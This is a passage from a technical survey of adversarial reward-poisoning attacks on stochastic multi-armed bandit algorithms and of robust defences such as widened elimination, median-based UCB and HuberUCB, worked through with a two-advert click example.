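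If rewards are unbounded, an attacker needs an even smaller budget against UCB. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack with a total budget of order √(log T). UCB's bonus for an arm it has pulled only once or twice is of order √(log T), so one reduction of about that size can keep the algorithm away from the arm for the remaining rounds. The attacker doesn't know T, so it makes the reduction exponentially larger each time the learner returns to the arm. The learner then pulls each non-target arm at most about ½ log log T times, which rounds up to two when T is one million.

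In simulations of a million rounds with two arms, a gap of 1 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, Zuo's attack on UCB used an average attack budget of 15.9, while Jun and colleagues' attack used 241.7. Zuo's version for Thompson sampling used 19.7.

Zuo also proves that any attack on UCB or Thompson sampling needs a budget of at least order √(log T). Epsilon-greedy requires order log T, because it keeps making random pulls and the attacker has to correct the average after them. Clicks also increase the budget needed, because an observed click rate cannot fall below 0. UCB's confidence radius then has to shrink below the target arm's click rate, which takes order log T pulls.

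These attacks are designed for particular algorithms, but *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives one that works without knowing the algorithm. The attacker estimates how far each arm's mean reward exceeds the target's, adds a margin for the uncertainty of the estimate, and subtracts the sum from the arm's reward. If the learner's regret on clean data is of order log T with high probability, the attack makes it pull the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, again with a total change to the rewards of order log T. In the paper's simulations, this total was much larger than for Jun and colleagues' specialised attack against UCB, but only slightly larger against epsilon-greedy.

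Liu and Shroff also consider a news site that records clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. The attacker can see the whole day's log before changing anything, and looks for the smallest change that makes the algorithm prefer the target. They simulated 1,000 such attacks on a log of 1,000 rounds with five arms, and all succeeded. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the recorded rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

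### Attackers who never see the arm

Some of these algorithms fail even against an attacker who doesn't see the learner's choices. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attack that follows a fixed schedule:

1. For a number of rounds, set every arm's reward to 0.
2. For some more rounds, set the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0.
3. Stop.

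While all rewards are 0, every arm has the same average, so the learner pulls the good arm often and records many zeros for it. The high rewards then push the target's average above its true mean. After the attack stops, the learner mostly pulls the target and tries the others too rarely for their averages to recover.

Xu and colleagues prove that this can cause linear regret in every "mean-based" algorithm that has sublinear regret on clean data. Mean-based algorithms, which include UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, choose arms using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. Against UCB, the attacker needs to alter on the order of K log T / μ² rounds, where μ is the target's mean. For the worse advert, this is about 173 rounds, ignoring constants. In a simulation with means of 0.9 and 0.8, altering the first 100 of 50,000 rounds was enough to keep both UCB and Thompson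 sampling on the worse arm.

Thompson sampling chooses arms at random, so random choice alone doesn't protect an algorithm, even in the corruption model. EXP3 withstands this attack because it doesn't rely on plain averages, but it is still vulnerable to an attacker who acts after the draw.

### Low clean regret makes an algorithm cheap to attack

The attacks above work because a good algorithm soon stops trying arms that look bad. More precisely, an algorithm with regret R on clean data suffers regret of order T against an attacker with a budget of order R. He et al. proved a result of this kind for linear bandits, and Zuo states it for separate arms. Comparing two worlds shows why it holds.

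- In the first world nobody attacks. Advert 1 has click probability 0.4 and advert 2 has 0.2. An algorithm with regret R shows advert 2 at most R/0.2 = 5R times on average.
- In the second world advert 2 has click probability 0.6, so it is the better one. Each time the learner shows it, the attacker erases the click, if there is one, with probability 2/3. Advert 2 then appears to have click probability 0.2.

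The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it again shows advert 2 at most 5R times. Each showing uses 0.4 units of the attack budget on average, or at most 2R units in total. The platform loses 0.2 on each of the other page views, of which there are at least T − 5R.

Tsallis-INF's regret depends heavily on when the attacker acts. On clean data with a gap of 0.2, its regret is at most 406 clicks, so an attacker who sees the chosen arm before altering its reward can make it lose about 199,600 clicks by altering about 812 rewards on average. If an attacker with a budget of 1,000 must act before the arm is chosen, Tsallis-INF loses at most 3,720 clicks.

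Liu and Shroff describe their result as showing that no good bandit algorithm can survive such attacks, which is correct if "good" means logarithmic regret on clean data. But their argument also suggests a defence: accept higher regret on clean data so that a successful attack would exceed the attacker's budget.

### If the learner knows C

Wang and colleagues prove that even a learner who knows the attack budget C has regret of order KC in the worst case. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of Δ and the others give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0, which uses Δ of the budget. The attacker can therefore make the good arm look like the others for C/Δ pulls.

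The learner has to pull every arm more than C/Δ times to be sure of finding the good one. After (C/Δ) × K/2 rounds, at least half of the arms have been pulled at most C/Δ times. If the good arm is among them, the learner has seen only zeros, and its regret is about C × (K/2 − 1). With 100 arms and C = 1,000, the regret is about 49,000. For two arms the formula gives zero, but the lower bound of C/2 from the corruption model still applies.

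Under corruption, where the attacker acts before the learner picks an arm, it can cause a loss of order C, without the factor K. To hide the good arm, this attacker has to spend budget in every round. An attacker who sees the pick first spends budget only when the learner pulls the good arm, which is one round in K if the learner divides its pulls equally.

Widened elimination adds C/n to the confidence radius and matches the lower bound. Its regret is of order KC plus the sum of log T / Δ, whether the attacker moves before or after the draw. For the two adverts, with constants dropped, the regret is 200 + 69, or about 270 clicks, when C = 100 and about 2,070 when C = 1,000.

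The term log T / Δ is large when the gaps are small, so Wang and colleagues also analyse a version that stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls and plays the remaining ones equally. Its regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC whatever the gaps. No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT) + KC.

Widened elimination survives because its regret on clean data is high. When it allows for C = 1,000, it loses 3,400 clicks on clean data, so the attack in the two-worlds argument would take about 6,800 changes, well over the budget of 1,000.

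### If the learner doesn't know C

A learner that doesn't know the attack budget C can't tune its attack-free regret to the size of the attack. Suppose one algorithm has regret at most of order T^a + C^b for every C.

- With C = 0, its regret is at most of order T^a.
- A budget of order T^a is therefore enough to make it lose of order T.
- At C = T^a, the bound is T^a + T^(ab). This has to be at least of order T, so ab is at least 1.

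So b is at least 1/a. An algorithm with √T regret on clean data must have a bound that grows at least as fast as C². For an algorithm with logarithmic regret, a budget of order log T is enough to cause a loss of order T. Any fixed power of log T is far below T, so no bound of the form log T + C^b can hold, even if a power of log T replaces the first term. BARBAT and Tsallis-INF achieve bounds of this form under corruption without knowing C, but no algorithm can do so when the attacker acts after seeing the arm.

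| Regret on clean data | Budget that can cause a loss of order T, for T = 1,000,000 | Smallest possible power of C |
|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | no power is enough |
| T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 2 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 1.33 |

The budgets leave out constants. For bounds of the form T^a × C^b, the same reasoning shows that b must be at least 1/a − 1.

The simplest option is to guess the attack budget. Widened elimination with a guess of √(T/K), which is 707 for the adverts, has regret of order √(KT) up to logarithms if the guess is high enough. If it isn't, the regret may be linear. Wang and colleagues' phased elimination algorithm makes this transition smoother. It plays in phases that double in length and bases each decision only on data from the current phase. The attack budget it assumes starts at √(T/K) and later halves from phase to phase until it is about 1.

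If C is at most √(T/K), the algorithm is safe from dropping the best arm while its assumed budget is above C, but may drop it afterwards. Let L be the length of the first phase in which the assumed budget is too low. Each arm gets at least L/K pulls in that phase, so the attack can hide a difference of only about CK/L, and the remaining arms are nearly as good as the best. The game cannot last much longer than C × L rounds, because the assumed budget halves each time the phase length doubles. Multiplying these two bounds gives a loss of order KC², so the total regret is of order √(KT) + KC² up to logarithms. This matches the smallest possible power of C when the clean regret is √T.

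The other approach, model selection, runs about log₂ T copies of a variant of widened elimination, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which to follow. The best copy is the one whose assumed budget is just above C, but searching for it adds to the regret. The regret is of order KC√T with the master algorithm CORRAL and √(KC) × T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, up to logarithms. Each bound has the smallest possible power of C for its power of T. These bounds hold on average, whereas those for phased elimination hold with high probability on a single run.

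The table applies the bounds to the two adverts, dropping constants and all logarithmic factors except the log T in log T / Δ.

| Budget C | C known: log T / Δ + KC | Phased elimination: √(KT) + KC² | Model selection: KC√T | Model selection: √(KC) × T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 | 21,400 | 200,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,070 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 447,000 |

The platform can lose at most 200,000 clicks, by always showing the worse advert. With C = 1,000, all three bounds for an unknown budget exceed this maximum, so they guarantee nothing. With C = 100, only phased elimination gives a useful bound, and it is about 80 times the bound for a known budget.

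The loss with these adverts would be smaller, since the bound covers gaps of every size and a gap of 0.2 is hard to hide. With C = 100, the assumed budget first falls below the true one in a phase that shows each advert 4,096 times. With that many showings, 100 changes can move an average by only 0.024, so the algorithm would keep the better advert, drop the worse one by the end of the next phase, and lose at most about 3,300 clicks.

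Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms against Jun and colleagues' attack, with ten arms, 200,000 rounds and budgets of up to 9,000. UCB, BARBAR and the multi-layer race did poorly at the higher budgets. At C = 9,000, among the algorithms that weren't given the budget, only the model-selection ones kept their regret sublinear. The theory doesn't explain this, because even at C = 3,000 all three bounds for an unknown budget are far above the largest possible loss. The attack targets UCB-type algorithms, so one designed for the new algorithms might do more damage.

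### Settling for a fixed share of the best reward

No single algorithm can have sublinear regret against every attack with a sublinear budget, so Zuo aims instead for a fixed share of the best possible reward, such as 95%. This standard is called a competitive ratio. Wang and colleagues consider it coarser than regret because it permits a loss proportional to T even when the attack is small.

One of Zuo's two algorithms pulls the arm with the best average most of the time and each other arm with a small fixed probability ρ. For two adverts and a target of 95%, ρ is 0.025. An attacker with C = 1,000 who erases clicks on the better advert can keep its average below 0.4 for about 5,000 showings. The platform shows that advert once in 40 page views while it looks worse, so the deception lasts about 200,000 page views and the platform loses about 39,000 clicks. It loses about 4,000 more from the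 forced showings of the worse advert after that.

Ignoring noise, the attack adds a loss of about C/ρ, and forced exploration adds ρΔT even without an attack. The loss from the attack reaches ΔT when C equals ρΔT, which is 5,000 clicks here. This budget equals the algorithm's regret on clean data, as the two-worlds argument predicts. Zuo's simulations with 100,000 rounds and C = 1,000 show the same trade-off: more exploration finds the better arm sooner but adds more regret later.

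Zuo's other algorithm picks arms with probabilities that rise exponentially with their averages. Its guarantee holds only for sufficiently long games, and the required length can be very large. With two arms and a target of 95%, the algorithm is about 10¹² times less likely to pick an arm whose observed average is 0 than the leader. An attacker who erases the first few clicks on the better advert could therefore keep it off the page for all million page views.

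Extra information can also let the learner achieve sublinear regret. Wang and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Rangi and colleagues in which the learner does this by verifying some of the rewards it sees.

### Knowing C when arms share features

Similar results about knowing the budget exist for linear bandits with d features. He et al. study the contextual version, in which the available options change from round to round, and prove a regret bound of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner knows C. This matches the lower bound.

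The algorithm estimates the feature weights by regression, giving less weight to observations of options it knows little about. One altered reward can distort the estimate most when there are few other data on similar options. A threshold α limits each observation's influence, so the whole attack can shift the estimates by at most about αC, measured on the same scale as the random noise. Setting α to about √d/C keeps this shift no larger than the noise, which is of order √d. The learner must know C to choose α.

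If the algorithm doesn't know C, it can set α as though C were √T. Its regret is then of order d√T for any attack up to √T, and possibly linear for larger ones. He and colleagues prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has this sharp threshold. They note that an algorithm with higher regret on clean data, such as T^0.75, might still have sublinear regret under larger attacks, which fits the trade-off for separate arms.

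The algorithm of Di and Gu also needs C as an input. A learner could again guess √T, and the bound would hold for every smaller budget, but its dC term would then be d√T even when nobody attacks. With 100 features, 1,000 actions and a million rounds, that term is 100,000, while the rest of the bound, √(dT log K), is about 26,000. A learner who has to guess therefore gets a guarantee several times weaker than one who knows there is no attack.

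## Attacks on a fixed fraction of rounds: which gaps can still be learned

The total amount of interference can keep growing for as long as the game lasts, as it does when bots make up a tenth of a platform's visitors and generate false page views. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari (2019) study bandits in education, where the rewards are often people's ratings. They cite studies in which 2% to 30% of paid online participants gave low-quality answers, even after screening for fraud.

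Fractional attack models limit the share ε of observations that may be false, with no separate limit on the total. The harm depends mainly on who decides which observations are false.

### Who chooses the false observations

The literature contains three versions of the limit:

- A coin decides. In each round the learner sees a genuine reward with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it sees a value from some other distribution, which the attacker picks. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964.
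- The attacker decides, up to a share ε of each arm's rewards. Niss and Tewari's attacker knows all true rewards in advance and sees which arm the learner pulls. At every moment, at most a share ε of the rewards seen so far from any one arm may be false.
- The attacker decides, up to a share ε of all rounds, and may pick any εT rounds it likes.

The coin model fits a platform where bots are a constant share of traffic. Each page view comes from a bot with probability ε, whichever advert the page shows, and the bot chooses whether to click. The model also fits plain error. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) give the example of a beekeeper who compares mite treatments by counting dead mites by hand and sometimes miscounts. In their version, "Nature" tosses the coin, and the corruption does not depend on what the learner has done.

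*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes three levels of attacker within the coin model. An oblivious attacker fixes the distributions of the false values before the game. A prescient attacker knows all past and future true rewards and which rounds the coin will select. A malicious attacker can also make the selection depend on the true rewards, for example by interfering mostly when a visitor would have clicked.

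### A share of all rounds amounts to a budget

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who may falsify any εT rounds has a budget of C = εT and can use all of it on the best arm. With ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000, the attacker can change 10,000 rewards, whereas erasing about 104 clicks is enough to ruin UCB.

By the two-worlds argument for attacks after the draw, an attacker needs about 2R changes to defeat an algorithm that loses R clicks on clean data. So 10,000 changes suffice against any algorithm that would lose fewer than 5,000 clicks without an attack, and the platform then loses about 195,000. The attacker's budget of εT changes grows in proportion to T, so however small ε is, the attacker can defeat any algorithm with sublinear regret on clean data once T is large enough. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret in this model.

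### When two arms look the same

In the coin model a learner can still do well, provided the gap is large enough. The threshold follows from a short calculation.

Suppose an arm's true rewards have distribution P and a share 1 − ε of the observations is genuine. The learner then sees each outcome with at least 1 − ε times its probability under P. To make this arm look like another with distribution Q, the attacker needs a single distribution that gives each outcome at least 1 − ε times the larger of its probabilities under P and Q.

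Added up over all outcomes, the larger of P and Q comes to 1 + d. Here d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Since a distribution adds up to 1, a suitable one exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + d) ≤ 1, or

d ≤ ε / (1 − ε).

When this holds, the attacker can make the two arms look identical no matter which is better. Regret is then at least ΔT/2 in one of the two cases, as in the shift model beyond its threshold.

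For two adverts with click probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, d is the gap, 0.2, and the threshold is ε = 1/6. If a sixth of page views come from bots that always click on the worse advert and never on the better one, the better advert's click rate falls to 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the worse advert's rises to 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 = 0.5. Every algorithm can then lose 100,000 clicks, even though the bots never react to the learner.

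Many papers assume Gaussian (bell-curve) rewards instead. With variance 1 and a gap of Δ, the two curves cross halfway between the means, and d = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Solving for Δ gives the smallest gap that a learner can still detect:

Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

*CRIMED* defines this quantity and proves that logarithmic regret is possible for larger gaps but not for smaller ones. (The formula in the paper's introduction has a misprint and would give a negative gap.)

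| Share of false observations, ε | Gap must exceed: clicks | Gap must exceed: Gaussian rewards, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | no gap is enough | no gap is enough |

The attack that hides a Gaussian gap gives the worse arm false rewards with values that are common among the better arm's genuine rewards, so discarding outliers would not remove them.

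Basu and colleagues measure the difficulty with a "corrupted gap", (1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the two adverts, σ is 0.49 and the corrupted gap reaches zero at ε = 0.17, close to the exact value of 1/6. For Gaussian arms at ε = 0.1, it reaches zero at Δ = 0.22, although the attacker can hide gaps of up to 0.28. The formula uses only the spread of the rewards, but their exact distribution also matters.

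An attacker who picks which observations to falsify needs a smaller share, because it can falsify only those whose values will change. A bot that never clicks changes nothing on the 40% of the better advert's page views where a real visitor wouldn't have clicked either. Niss and Tewari's attacker can instead erase one in six of the better advert's clicks and add a click to one in six of the worse advert's non-clicks. Both adverts then appear to have a click rate of 0.5, and only 10% of each advert's observations are false.

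In general, an attacker with this freedom can make any two arms with d up to 2ε indistinguishable. For Gaussian arms at ε = 0.1, that raises the smallest learnable gap from 0.28 to 0.51. In Niss and Tewari's example, the attacker corrupts only the worse arm's rewards, and they conclude that learning is impossible once ε exceeds the gap. Because the attacker can split its corruption between both arms, learning is already impossible once ε reaches about half the gap.

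The same limit appears when the task is to name the best arm. Altschuler and colleagues subtract from each gap the error in the two arms' estimates that no amount of data can remove, and call the result the effective gap. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of pulls needed both depend on this effective gap. They compare the problem to asking people only for their decade of birth, which can never reveal the median age to the year. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that the attack leaves the best arm looking best.

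### Why regret stays logarithmic above the threshold

When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a coin lets the attacker corrupt each round with probability ε, the attacker can push the best arm's observed mean no lower than (1 − ε)μ*, where μ* is its true mean. It can push a worse arm's observed mean no higher than (1 − ε)μ + ε, where μ is that arm's true mean. If the true gap is Δ = μ* − μ, the observed gap is at least (1 − ε)Δ − ε, which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds the threshold ε/(1 − ε).

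This is the per-round shift model again, so ordinary UCB works without modification and without knowing ε. It pulls a worse arm at most about

8 log T / ((1 − ε)Δ − ε)²

times. The bound holds even if the attacker reacts to the learner's choices, as long as the coin is independent of the true rewards.

An attacker with a budget of C = εT can make about the same number of changes but do far more damage. Lykouris and colleagues showed that such an attacker can force a loss of order C on any algorithm, and with these two adverts the loss is about C/2. The table compares the two limits over a million rounds.

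| ε | False page views, about | Gap left under the coin | UCB's regret under the coin, at most about | Regret that a budget of εT can force on any algorithm, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.188 | 625 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 0.14 | 1,130 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.08 | 3,450 | 50,000 |
| 0.15 | 150,000 | 0.02 | 55,300 | 75,000 |

The difference grows with the number of rounds. Over a billion rounds with ε = 0.1, UCB's bound under the coin rises to only about 5,200 clicks, while the loss an attacker can force with the budget rises to 50 million.

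An attacker with a budget can choose which rounds to corrupt. To ruin UCB, it has to make about the first 173 showings of the better advert all look like failures. If a coin instead selects each round for corruption with probability ε = 0.1, the attacker can corrupt only about 17 of those showings and erase about 10 clicks, so the observed click rate stays near 0.54. The chance that the coin selects even half of the 173 showings is below 10⁻³⁸.

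Most of the other false page views come later, when the platform is already showing the better advert nearly all the time. They can hold its observed click rate down to 0.54, but the worse advert's rate cannot rise above about 0.46, so the platform keeps showing the better one. The attacker cannot move these later false views to the start.

Niss and Tewari's simulations show how much timing matters. A learner chose among five options with ratings of up to 10, where the best option averaged 9 and the others 8, for 1,000 rounds with ε of 0.05 or 0.1. When a coin picked the false ratings, UCB variants built for contaminated data did only slightly worse than without an attack. When the same share of false ratings came at the very start, every algorithm they tested did poorly, though Tsallis-INF and EXP3++ partly recovered. (Niss and Tewari left out BARBAR, which in so short a game would still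 be choosing at random in its first epoch.)

The coin has an advantage over a budget only when the gap is above the threshold. If the gaps may take any value, an attacker can use two arms just under ε/(1 − ε) apart and make any algorithm lose about εT / (2(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.1 that is about 55,600 clicks, as much as a budget of εT can force. But these large losses occur only when the arms are close together, since an advert that the attacker can pass off as the best has a true click rate within about 0.11 of the best one's.

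### False rewards of limited size

Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, combined a limit on how often false rewards occur with a limit B on the size of each change. The learner doesn't need to know B. Their algorithm, RUCB-MAB, is UCB with the confidence radius added to the median of each arm's rewards instead of their average.

False rewards can shift a median by only a limited amount. If a tenth of the observations are false and all lie above the genuine ones, the observed median sits at the 55.6th percentile of the genuine rewards. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, this is a shift of 0.14. Shifting the better arm down and the worse one up by this amount closes a gap of 0.28, which is exactly the threshold. The median can therefore detect any Gaussian gap that another method could. Once the learner has enough rewards for the medians to stabilize, it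 pulls a worse arm of order log T / (Δ − Δ_min)² times.

The limit on the size of false rewards matters because the median of a single reward is that reward. When T is one million, the confidence radius after one pull is about 5.3. Suppose the learner's first reward from the best arm is a false −10, while the other arm's mean is 0. The best arm's median plus its confidence radius is then about −4.7, and the learner never tries it again. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can do this in one run out of ten. Guan and colleagues use such an attack to show that RUCB-MAB fails when false rewards can be arbitrarily large.

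Niss and Tewari point out that the guarantee for RUCB-MAB covers only Gaussian rewards. When the rewards are clicks, the median can fail even without an attack. If two adverts have click rates of 6% and 4%, both medians are 0, so the algorithm cannot tell the adverts apart. An algorithm that compares averages can distinguish them as long as fewer than about 2% of page views are false.

Kapoor and colleagues measure clean regret and a mixed quantity, which compares the best arm's true rewards with the altered rewards the learner saw. The mixed quantity differs from clean regret by up to εBT on average, so it can grow linearly even if the learner always plays the best arm. Niss and Tewari reject the mixed quantity because it can also be negative when the attacker inflates the rewards.

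The 2014 model of Seldin and Slivkins, in which EXP3++ keeps its regret to a power of log T, also limits rewards to between 0 and 1. For the two adverts, it allows at most 5% of rewards to be false, well below the share that would make the adverts indistinguishable. The attacker chooses which arms' rewards to falsify, and in which rounds, before the game starts, so it cannot target the random extra pulls that EXP3++ uses to estimate the gaps.

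Their approach relies on a narrow range of possible rewards, as Altschuler and colleagues show with a survey of academic salaries. If salaries run from zero to a million dollars, falsifying a tenth of the answers can move the average by about $100,000, but the median moves much less if most salaries lie close together.

### If the learner doesn't know how many observations are false

If an advert's observed click rate settles at q and up to a fraction ε of the observations may be false, its true click rate can be anything from (q − ε)/(1 − ε) to q/(1 − ε), as long as these lie between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5 and at most 1% of observations are false, the true rate is between 0.495 and 0.505. If up to 10% may be false, it is between 0.44 and 0.56, and if up to half may be false, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

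*CRIMED* proves more generally that, without a known upper limit on ε below one half, no procedure can produce valid, informative confidence intervals for an arm's true mean. The learner doesn't need the exact value of ε if it has such a limit. The result settled a question that Wang and Ramdas raised in 2023. If half the data come from a distribution P and half from Q, they fit a true distribution P with false observations from Q as well as they fit the reverse. Any procedure for building intervals can also test whether the mean lies below some level, and the paper shows that such a test would need an unlimited number of observations.

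The paper also concludes that logarithmic regret is impossible without such a limit, although UCB achieves it on click data without knowing ε. The result in *CRIMED* requires one algorithm to do well on every problem in a class, whatever the attacker does, and no gap is learnable as ε approaches one half, whereas UCB's bound applies only if the rewards are bounded and the gap exceeds ε/(1 − ε).

A platform can therefore run UCB without knowing ε and do well if bots are rare, but it cannot tell from its own data whether they are. If the observed click rates settle at 0.54 and 0.46, the first advert is certainly better only if fewer than 8% of page views are false, because a larger share could have reversed the order.

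Methods that discard suspicious rewards need a value for ε. Niss and Tewari's algorithm, crUCB, drops a fixed share of each arm's highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. That share must be at least ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem also requires the share to be at most Δ/(4(Δ + 4)), which is 1.2% for the two adverts.

In practice the method seems more forgiving. For the ratings in Niss and Tewari's simulations, the corresponding limit is about 0.6%, yet crUCB coped with 5% and 10%. Its results changed little when they set the share of false ratings too high or slightly too low, or when they allowed for false ratings and there were none. The results were much more sensitive to the figure for the spread of the rewards, which crUCB also needs in advance. However, the simulated attacker was simple, and Niss and Tewari note that it didn't use all the power their model allows.

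## Unbounded attacks on a fraction of rounds: median and Huber algorithms

Ordinary UCB can keep its regret logarithmic when clicks are falsified at random, because a false click is still only 0 or 1. Now suppose that each observation is again false with probability ε, but a false value can be any number, such as a reported sale of a million dollars.

Logarithmic regret is possible even under these attacks, provided the gaps between arms are large enough. Guan and colleagues, Basu and colleagues, and the paper *CRIMED* each give an algorithm that achieves it. The algorithms replace the average with an estimate that extreme values cannot move far, and they keep sampling arms that look bad.

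### Why averages fail, and why a median can fail too

One false value of size M moves the average of n rewards by about M/n. After 1,000 pulls of an arm, UCB's confidence radius is about 0.17, but one false reward of −10,000 lowers the arm's average by 10. More data doesn't help, because the attacker keeps adding false values. If 1% of the best arm's observations are −1,000, its average settles about 10 below its true mean, and any algorithm that compares averages will rank another arm higher.

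A median limits this damage only while most of an arm's observations are genuine, so a single false first reward could stop RUCB-MAB (UCB with medians) from ever returning to the best arm. If the bonus uses the current round t in place of the horizon, it does grow, but slowly. For an arm pulled once, it is √(2 log t), which reaches 10 only after about 5 × 10²¹ rounds. With ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds in one run out of ten, so the expected regret is about ΔT/10 or more.

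The table shows how quickly the danger recedes with more data. It gives the probability that most of an arm's observations are false.

| Pulls of the arm | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 8% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 2.6% |

The probability falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so on the order of log T pulls make it smaller than 1/T. UCB with medians fails because it can stop sampling an arm long before reaching that many pulls.

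### Scheduled exploration

Guan and colleagues fix this by scheduling extra pulls. Their attacker can choose each false value in response to everything that has happened so far. Their algorithm med-E-UCB (median-based, exploration-aided UCB) divides the game into blocks of G rounds:

1. Pull each arm b log G times.
2. At the start of every later block, pull each arm a few more times, so that its scheduled pulls keep pace with b log t.
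3. In all other rounds, pull the arm with the highest sum of its median and a bonus √(ω log t / n), where n is its number of pulls.

With b = 4 and G = 1,000, each arm gets 28 scheduled pulls at the start, 3 more in the second block and 47 in total over 100,000 rounds.

The proof rests on a simple count. Suppose at most a share s of an arm's n observations are false. For the median to fall below some value x, at least half of the observations must lie below x. At most sn of these are false, so at least (½ − s)n genuine rewards must lie below x. If the genuine distribution has a probability of only ½ − s − g below x, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−2ng²). The observed median therefore stays, apart from noise, between the arm's (½ − s) and (½ + s) quantiles. (The q quantile of a distribution is the value that a share q of the draws fall below.)

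The theorem assumes that for some s above ε, the best arm's (½ − s) quantile is higher than the (½ + s) quantile of every other arm. The best arm then keeps the highest median even if the attacker pushes its median as low as possible and the others as high as possible. The theorem also assumes that the reward densities near these quantiles are at least some positive number l, because a median is unreliable where data are sparse. The expected number of pulls of a worse arm is then at most

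b log(2T) + 4ω log T / D² + 2 + 2π²/3,

where D is the difference between the two quantiles. The constants must satisfy b ≥ 2/(s − ε)² and ω ≥ 2/l², among other conditions. The bound has the same order as UCB's without an attack, even though the number of false values grows in proportion to T.

Guan and colleagues also give a bound on the regret of a single run that holds with probability 1 − δ, but it includes 2K/δ pulls of every worse arm, or 2,000 pulls of each when there are ten arms and δ = 0.01.

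Their other algorithm, med-ε-greedy, pulls each arm c times and then, in round t, picks a random arm with probability cK/t and the arm with the highest median otherwise. (The ε in its name refers to the random pulls, not to the contamination fraction.) It needs no separate schedule because the random pulls supply order log T observations of every arm. It also doesn't need smooth reward distributions, so its theorem covers clicks. For the two adverts, the theorem applies when fewer than 10% of page views are false. With ε = 0.05, however, c must exceed 3,200, and the bound is about 32,000 clicks, compared with 1,130 for plain UCB. Medians are useful against huge false values, which can't occur with clicks.

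### Tests with extreme values

Guan and colleagues simulated ten arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and means 2, 4, 6, ..., 20. In each round, with probability 0.125 or 0.3, the attacker drew a number between 0 and 1,800, subtracted it from the reward if the learner had pulled the best arm, and added it otherwise. Even at the lower probability, this lowers the best arm's average observed reward to about −92 and raises the others' by about 112. The results are averages over 20 runs of 100,000 rounds each.

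The regret of both median algorithms grew logarithmically, and they eventually pulled the best arm almost all the time. The regret of UCB, epsilon-greedy, EXP3, RUCB-MAB and a UCB variant for heavy-tailed rewards grew linearly.

The two median algorithms also did much better than versions of UCB and epsilon-greedy that drop a share α of the highest and lowest rewards before averaging. The experiment set α equal to the attack probability ε, which probably explains part of the difference. An arm's share of false rewards exceeds ε by chance about half the time, and the false values left after trimming can be in the hundreds, while the gap between the best two arms is 2.

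Of the two median algorithms, med-E-UCB did slightly better, perhaps because it explored less. Its 47 scheduled pulls of each arm added about 4,200 to its regret. With c = 10, med-ε-greedy makes about 79 exploratory pulls of each arm, which add about 7,100. Choosing at random throughout would give a regret of 900,000.

The simulation doesn't test the theorem, though, because it set both b and the bonus constant ω to 4, and the theorem needs larger values. For a gap of 2, the quantile assumption requires s below 0.341, so the condition b ≥ 2/(s − ε)² requires b to be at least about 43 for ε = 0.125 and about 1,170 for ε = 0.3. With b = 1,170, the schedule would assign about 13,500 pulls to each of the ten arms, or 135,000 in total, but the game has only 100,000 rounds. Choosing s close to 0.341 keeps b low but makes D nearly zero, so the other term of the bound becomes very large. The density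 of a Gaussian with variance 1 never exceeds 0.4, so ω has to be at least 12.6.

The algorithm can still work with b = 4 because the scheduled pulls continue. At ε = 0.3, there is about a 2% chance that at least half of the best arm's first 28 observations are false. When that happens, later pulls can correct the median.

Guan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on real radios. A transmitter and a receiver shared five channels and chose one every two seconds for the next packet. The reward was the signal quality, which averaged 41, 37, 35, 31 and 28 decibels on the five channels. A jammer attacked with probability 0.125 or 0.3 and cut the quality to between 5 and 10 decibels. After 2,000 rounds, both median algorithms were almost always using the best channel, while RUCB-MAB and the versions based on averages did worse. The jamming lowered the quality by at most about 36 decibels, so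 the attack was much milder than the simulated one. The test shows that the algorithms can work on real measurements for a little over an hour, which is far shorter than the horizons at which the theorem becomes informative.

### HuberUCB

A median estimates the mean correctly only if the distribution is symmetric. Sales figures usually aren't, since most customers spend little and a few spend a lot. Basu and colleagues therefore use an estimator that Huber introduced in 1964, which lies between the average and the median. It is the number θ for which the differences between the rewards and θ, each capped at β in size, add up to zero.

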